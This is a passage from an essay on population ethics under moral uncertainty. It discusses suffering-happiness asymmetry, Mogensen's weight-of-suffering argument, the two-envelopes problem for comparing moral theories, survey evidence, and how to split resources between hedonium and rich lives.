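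Derek Parfit found a similar problem in 1984 with the view that the value of good lives diminishes as more people live at the same time but the badness of wretched lives doesn't. He imagined a future in which one person in ten billion has a wretched life. On this view, the future would be very bad if everyone lived in a single century but very good if the same people were spread over ten billion centuries. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that treating time and space alike doesn't solve the problem, because adding more groups exactly like a very good one could still make the whole very bad. Suppose good planets follow the curve above, and each also contains a few wretched lives that together count as −0.001. One planet is worth 0.499, but a thousand identical planets are worth 0.999 − 1, which is slightly less than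 zero.

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit argues that additional suffering is no less bad when there is already a lot of it, and that we can't plausibly apply diminishing value only to good lives. He therefore rejects diminishing value for both good lives and suffering. He adds that no number of much less good lives could be better than many lives of high quality. So a pluralist can deny that hedonium makes up for a lack of friendship without putting a limit on the value of friendship.

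### A ceiling for each kind of experience

Forethought's more recent *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a limit on how much value each kind of experience can add. MacAskill, who developed the idea with Christian Tarsney, holds that the first few instances of a kind of joy add a lot of value, and that near-copies add less and less. In a simplified version with nine kinds of experience, a world that repeats a single kind is worth at most 6, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full version, each kind would cover only a tiny part of the whole, so a universe of identical hedonium would be worth almost nothing compared with a varied one.

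The cost ratio depends heavily on whether varied suffering counts as worse than repeated suffering. MacAskill leans slightly towards thinking that varied tortures are worse than one torture repeated, in which case the worst future would need variety too. But in *The Saturation View*, a follow-up post that answers readers' comments, he also allows a version with many kinds of good and only one kind of bad. A civilization could then do as much harm by repeating whichever agony takes the fewest resources to produce as by inventing a trillion different ones, but it would have to produce every kind of joy to get near the best future. A pluralist who accepted this version would have a reason to think that variety is necessary for good but not for harm, which the argument from complexity otherwise has to assume.

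Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that capping the badness of suffering means a billion tortured lives could count the same as a trillion, while leaving it uncapped lets tiny chances of immense suffering dominate every decision. MacAskill concedes the dilemma and calls it the strongest argument against his view. He would soften it by setting the floor so low that additional suffering would stop making things worse only at astronomical scales. The Cosmos Institute also objects that he chose the mathematics to produce the verdicts he wanted. He acknowledges this, and it limits how much the model can support any claim about k, because someone who already believes that repetition spoils joy but not agony can build that belief into the formula.

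If the lower limit on value is further from zero than the upper limit, some large and varied population of suffering lives would be so bad that no amount of good could make up for it. MacAskill is unsure whether this is a problem or an advantage.

### Mogensen's argument

A related conclusion follows from premises that don't involve a ceiling or resources. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) starts from two claims that many people find plausible. The first is that some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion lives of unbroken agony, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living. The second is that enough lives not worth living, even if only mildly bad, can outweigh any population of good lives, however large and happy.

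He also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that which outcome is better doesn't depend on people the choice doesn't affect. The argument then has two steps.

1. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a thousand mildly bad ones. Replacing each tortured life with a thousand mildly bad ones, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion mildly bad ones. That contradicts the first claim, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of mildly bad lives.
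2. Take any number of blissful lives. By the second claim, enough mildly bad lives would outweigh them. But one tortured life is worse than all of those mildly bad lives together, so it outweighs the blissful lives too.

It would therefore be better to add nobody to the world than to add one tortured life and any number of blissful ones. Anyone who accepts this cannot assign torture a finite k, even if engineers can produce friendship with as few resources as pain.

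Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, and he doubts that ordinary intuitions support it. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child, and many readers sympathize with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child, since leaving achieves no good and the child still suffers. He considers a different case, in which the child lives in a distant country and her misery does not sustain the city's happiness, but rescuing her would destroy it. There, he would no longer judge it unjustified to leave her in misery for the sake of the city's happiness.

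The most serious problem with the conclusion is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, because a future with many people will almost certainly include some tortured lives. One could define a tortured life as one so bad that perhaps nobody will ever live it. One could also say that we have other reasons to preserve humanity, since the argument is about which outcomes are better and does not settle what anyone should do.

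Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable helps little, because the same reasoning then shows that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of bliss. If that number is ten billion, it is still tiny compared with the 10<sup>28</sup> people who, on one estimate, will live in the future. People who accept a ceiling on positive value can reject Mogensen's assumption about unaffected people, because on their view the value of a new good life depends on how many already exist. But if they set no limit on how bad suffering can be in total, they reach much the same result, because enough torture will outweigh any value the ceiling allows.

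Rejecting the first claim normally means accepting that ten billion lives of excruciating agony would be better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. Some philosophers accept this, and total utilitarians have to.

The second claim seems the easiest for a pluralist to give up. Mogensen describes a theory that assigns each life two numbers, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. Any gain in the first number outweighs any loss in the second, so a few excellent lives can make up for any number of mildly bad ones. Torture can still count heavily by lowering the first number. Deep goods can then make up for torture at some finite rate, so k is finite again. But if simple bliss raises only the second number, hedonium no longer sets an upper limit on k.

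## Deciding when unsure whether the good is simple or complex

A hedonist who agrees with Shulman will think that the best and worst feasible futures are equally far from zero, while many pluralists will think the worst is much further. Suppose Lena thinks the two views are equally likely, and that k is 1 if hedonism is true and 100 if pluralism is true.

She could average the value of each future across the two views, but she first has to decide how the two views' scales compare. Suppose the worst future is equally bad on both views, at −1. The best future is then worth 1 if hedonism is true and 0.01 if pluralism is true, for an average of 0.505, so k is about 2. Suppose instead that the best future is equally good on both views, at 1. The worst future is then worth −1 if hedonism is true and −100 if pluralism is true, for an average of −50.5, so k is about 50.

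Lena's confidence in each view and her beliefs about energy are the same in both calculations, which differ only in the shared unit. With agony as the unit, the combined k is the harmonic mean of 1 and 100, which stays close to the smaller number. With the best future as the unit, it is the ordinary average, which depends mostly on the larger number. Even if Lena were 99% confident in pluralism, k would be about 50 with agony as the unit and 99 with the best future as the unit.

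### The two-envelopes problem

Tomasik describes the same difficulty in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. You open one and find $100. The other contains either $50 or $200, an average of $125, so it seems you should switch. But you would have reasoned the same way if you had opened the other envelope.

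In Tomasik's version, you can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. An old estimate gave elephants about a quarter as many neurons as humans. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an animal's pain matters in proportion to its number of neurons and a 50% chance that every animal's pain matters equally. If you set the value of helping the human at 1, helping the two elephants is worth either 0.5 or 2, an average of 1.25, so you should help the elephants. But if you set the value of helping the elephants at 1, helping the human is worth either 2 or 0.5, which also averages 1.25, so you should help the human.

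Tomasik also gives an example closer to Lena's problem. Jim has a mostly painless childhood and dies of cancer at 23 after months of suffering. A traditional utilitarian thinks his life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, and a negative utilitarian, who gives suffering more weight, thinks the reverse. If both views value his happiness at 10, his suffering counts as −1 or −100, and averaging the two views makes his life bad. If both value his suffering at −1, his happiness counts as 10 or 0.1, and the average makes his life good.

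The problem doesn't arise for someone who is sure of their values and unsure only of the facts. In the earlier example with invented numbers, k was 150 if a hundredth of a mind could be in agony and 1.5 if agony needed a whole mind. A pluralist who thinks these two possibilities equally likely can fix the value of an hour of agony and an hour of rich life, then average the harm that a joule could do. This gives a k of about 76, whichever unit they use.

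Two moral theories have no common scale. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks options, but it makes that theory dominate any average of the two. Tomasik concludes that people shouldn't average across moral theories. He prefers to imagine a "moral parliament" with a faction for each view, where the factions bargain and divide the resources between their projects.

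### Whether agony could be the unit

Michael St. Jules argues in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024) that people can often use human experience as the unit for moral weights, because we value our experiences directly. Learning which brain processes produce pain wouldn't make it worse, just as learning that water is H₂O didn't make it more important to us. So someone who is unsure which theory of consciousness is right can hold the badness of human pain fixed and ask how much of it other animals feel.

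This seems right for theories of consciousness, but St. Jules concedes that the problem arises again when comparing theories of well-being. Someone might think that an unpleasant experience matters either twice or half as much as a frustrated preference, and there seems to be no strong reason to hold the value of one fixed rather than the other.

Christian Tarsney proposes comparing only theories that share principles strong enough to support a comparison. Hedonists and pluralists plausibly share the principle that agony is bad because of how it feels. But they disagree about the value of bliss, since a pluralist whose k is 100 must think a joule of hedonium is worth at most a hundredth of what a hedonist thinks it is worth. This gives Lena a reason to use agony as the unit.

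MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, suggest looking at how a person would feel about changing their mind. In their example, Sophie values her family above strangers, then comes to value everyone equally. She might be disappointed if she now thinks family ties add no value, or feel wonder if she thinks she should regard everyone as family. She ranks outcomes the same way in both cases, but more is at stake in the second.

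Lena could also go from a k of 1 to a k of 100 in two ways. She might decide, after considering Nozick's experience machine, that bliss is worth a hundredth of what she thought, or she might decide that agony is a hundred times as bad as she thought. The argument from complexity supports only the first change, because it is about how little good a joule can produce. So if complexity is her only reason to doubt symmetry, agony seems the better unit and her combined k should be about 2. If she also suspects that suffering weighs more than she thought, her combined k should be higher.

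### Other ways to set the scale

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare several methods for combining moral views. One is to give two outcomes, such as extinction and the best feasible future, the same values on every view. Another is to equalize variance, rescaling each view so that its values for possible futures are as spread out as those of every other view. A third is to compare views in pairs and look for something each pair agrees on.

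They test these methods on three utilitarian views, one with no limits on value, one with only an upper limit, and one with both an upper and a lower limit. The choice is between two options:

- The cautious option has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

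Fixing extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 strongly favours the cautious option. On the view with only an upper limit, the worst future is then worth −10,000, so a 10% chance of it outweighs everything else. Equalizing variance shrinks that view's values and leaves the cautious option only slightly ahead. Comparing the views in pairs favours the ambitious option, because the unlimited view and the view with only an upper limit agree about how bad suffering is. The stakes are therefore highest on the unlimited view, where a common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing.

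The same methods give Lena a range of answers. In the table, the best and worst futures are always worth 1 and −1 on hedonism. For the variance rows, she assumes a 20% chance of the best future, a small chance of the worst, and otherwise an empty universe.

| What is equal on both views | Best and worst on pluralism | Average best | Average worst | Combined k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of the worst future | 0.01 and −1 | 0.505 | −1 | 2 |
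| Gap between worst and best | 0.02 and −2 | 0.51 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Variance, with a 1% chance of the worst | 0.04 and −4.2 | 0.52 | −2.6 | 5 |
| Variance, with a 0.01% chance of the worst | 0.37 and −37 | 0.69 | −19 | 28 |
| Goodness of the best future | 1 and −100 | 1 | −50.5 | 50.5 |

Comparing in pairs would presumably give her the first row, since the badness of agony is what the two views have in common.

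MacAskill and Moorhouse reject fixing two outcomes because the results depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers learned in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, someone using this method would have had to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its previous weight. This doesn't affect Lena, because a larger universe would improve the best future by the same factor under both of her views.

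Equalizing variance is attractive because it gives each view equal influence. Oddly, though, if Lena became a pluralist because she stopped valuing bliss, the method would require her to think agony 4 or 37 times as bad as before, even though she had learned nothing new about agony. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord raise a similar objection using the example of a man who gradually stops believing that art, other people and finally his own happiness have any value. On methods like this one, each time he stops valuing something, whatever he still values becomes more important. Gustafsson adds in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that equalizing variance can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory a person takes seriously.

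Lena might divide her confidence between the possible units. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, considers the claim that the scale that puts more at stake would then mostly determine the answer. He finds this plausible to some extent, though not for someone who thinks that scale very unlikely. But Lena's answer would still depend on whose numbers she holds fixed. If she gives the two extreme rows of the table equal credence, her combined k is about 34 with the hedonist's numbers fixed and about 3 with the pluralist's.

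### Doubts that run one way

Chi gives a reason to favour work on s-risks that doesn't depend on complexity. Like Vinding in his reply to Shulman, Chi points out that people who doubt the symmetry usually suspect that suffering is worse, and thinks the opposite suspicion is extremely rare. An extreme example is Mogensen's argument that some suffering is too bad for any amount of well-being to make up for.

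*Moral Uncertainty* goes further and holds that no reasonable view makes relieving suffering less important than promoting happiness. So someone who is unsure should favour relieving suffering more often than a classical utilitarian would.

If k is at least 1 on every view a person takes seriously, and above 1 on at least one, the combined k is above 1 whichever unit they choose. Someone who is 80% confident that k is 1 and 20% confident that it is 10 gets a combined k of about 1.2 with agony as the unit and 2.8 with the best future as the unit. The worst future is further from zero than the best future in both cases, but the choice of unit changes how much further.

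This stops being true if k might be below 1. Someone who gives equal credence to 2 and ½ gets 0.8 with one unit and 1.25 with the other, as with the elephants. Even a small credence in an extreme view can matter. Suppose someone gives 96% credence to symmetry and 4% to a view on which the best future is a hundred times as good as the worst is bad. With agony as the unit, the best future has an expected value of about 5 and the worst −1.

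Such a view isn't absurd for a pluralist. Complex goods could be Moore's organic unities and worth far more than their parts, and the claim in *Moral Uncertainty* compares suffering only with happiness. The same chapter also argues that people who are unsure about well-being should promote goods like knowledge, since no theory holds that knowledge in itself makes a life worse. But it warns that arguments from one-sided doubt often weaken when people consider other questions. For example, the case for vegetarianism as the safe choice weakens once people consider that buying beef causes more cows to exist, some with fairly happy lives.

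### The heaven and hell survey

When Chi posted the argument on LessWrong, a reader objected that leaning towards happiness isn't extremely rare. By the reader's count, about 10% of respondents to an online survey would choose a gamble between heaven and hell over certain oblivion, even if heaven were the less likely outcome.

Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) surveyed 1,090 people recruited through Twitter and Tumblr and told them to consider only their own happiness. One question asked how certain of going to heaven they would need to be to prefer a world with both heaven and hell to a world where death always ends in oblivion. Each answer implies a value of k, as with gambles between the best and worst futures. Someone who needs a 90% chance of heaven has a k of 9, and anyone who would accept less than 50% has a k below 1.

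But 69 people, about 6%, said they would accept certain hell. That can't mean they think heaven is better than hell is bad, because they would have no chance of heaven. They may think any existence is better than none, or they may have misread the question. They presumably make up more than half of the reader's 10%, which leaves about 4% who really lean towards happiness. Another 320 people, or 29%, demanded certain heaven, so no amount of bliss would compensate them for any risk of hell.

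The answers are weak evidence even about these respondents. One commenter said that some depictions of hell sounded fairly entertaining and would require only 60/40 odds of heaven, while other depictions would require near-certainty. Happier people were also slightly more willing to accept suffering rather than oblivion, so the answers may partly reflect how people's lives were going.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence, from 4,374 lay people. On average, participants thought that outweighing a given number of unhappy people takes a larger number of happy people, and they were more sensitive to suffering than to happiness. In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering calls this a weak asymmetry and argues that it supports a priority on preventing futures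 with many miserable beings.

The paper also reports that people think adding a happy person is as good as adding an equally unhappy person is bad. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for the Unjournal, has only weak confidence in that result because he expects such judgments to depend on which populations people can choose between.

Together, the surveys suggest that Chi is right about which way most people lean, but that "extremely rare" is too strong. None of the participants compared suffering with the best complex goods an advanced civilization could design.

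### One worst future and two best ones

Chi notes in a footnote that people disagree more about what is good than about what is bad. Chi concludes that a reasonable way to combine their views might be to focus more on reducing suffering, at least where the most efficient ways to increase happiness conflict with other goods, such as justice or diversity.

Disagreement about what is good would create a gap between the best and worst futures even if complex goods took no extra energy. Suppose k is 1 on both hedonism and pluralism, and agony is equally bad on both. A universe of dolorium is worth −1 on either view. But a universe of hedonium might be worth 1 on hedonism and 0 on pluralism, and the reverse might be true of a universe of rich lives. For someone who thinks the two views are equally likely, either of these good universes has an expected value of only 0.5, so the combined k is 2.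 With five equally likely views that each value only their own ideal, k would be 5. A future that was good on several views at once would narrow the gap.

Lena's averages for the best future were too high because they used a different ideal future for each view. Suppose she thinks that, if pluralism is true, a joule of hedonium is worth a tenth as much as a joule spent on rich lives, and that rich lives contain a hundredth as much pleasure per joule as hedonium. If she uses agony as the unit, a universe of hedonium is worth about 0.5 to her, so k is still about 2. If she uses the best future as the unit, no single future is worth more than 0.55, and k rises from 50 to about 92.

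People don't fully agree about what is bad. The LessWrong reader pointed out that in some Christian theology, people can't reach the best states without suffering. But on that view suffering is good for its effects, and it can still be bad in itself. A more serious disagreement is with people who think betrayal and false belief are far worse than agony. They would pick a different worst future from a hedonist, and would gain less from this argument.

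### Splitting the resources

Lena could have the civilization make some hedonium and some rich lives instead of choosing one. The table uses the same assumptions and shows how much of the best feasible value each split achieves.

| Use of resources | If hedonism is true | If pluralism is true |
|---|---|---|
| All hedonium | 100% | 10% |
| Half hedonium, half rich lives | 50.5% | 55% |
| All rich lives | 1% | 100% |

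Both a hedonist and a pluralist would say that an even split wastes nearly half the universe. The hedonist would object to the minds with memories, friends and hobbies that add little pleasure, and the pluralist to the bliss that nobody does anything with.

Averaging never favours an even split when value grows in proportion to resources, because the use of a joule that is best on average is best for every joule. With agony as the unit, moving 500 joules from hedonium to rich lives loses 495 units if hedonism is true and gains 4.5 if pluralism is true, so Lena should choose hedonium unless she is more than 99% confident in pluralism. With the best future as the unit, 53% confidence would be enough to choose rich lives. This is awkward for pluralists who welcome the low k that agony gives, because the same unit makes even a slight doubt about pluralism a reason to fill the universe with hedonium.

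A moral parliament could produce the even split, since each faction would control resources in proportion to Lena's confidence in its view. A parliament needs no shared unit, but Gustafsson argues that all methods that avoid comparing theories can lead to a series of choices that is worse according to every theory. If one faction were easy to satisfy, the factions might do better by dividing the galaxies unequally, as in Forethought's example of trade.

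Hedonists and pluralists both value preventing suffering. If we set the value of preventing a joule of dolorium at 1 on both views, a joule of hedonium is worth 1 on hedonism and almost nothing on pluralism. Lena thinks there is an even chance that hedonium and dolorium are exactly balanced, so for her a joule of hedonium is worth about 0.5 on average. She should therefore be willing to give up nearly two joules of hedonium to prevent one joule of dolorium.
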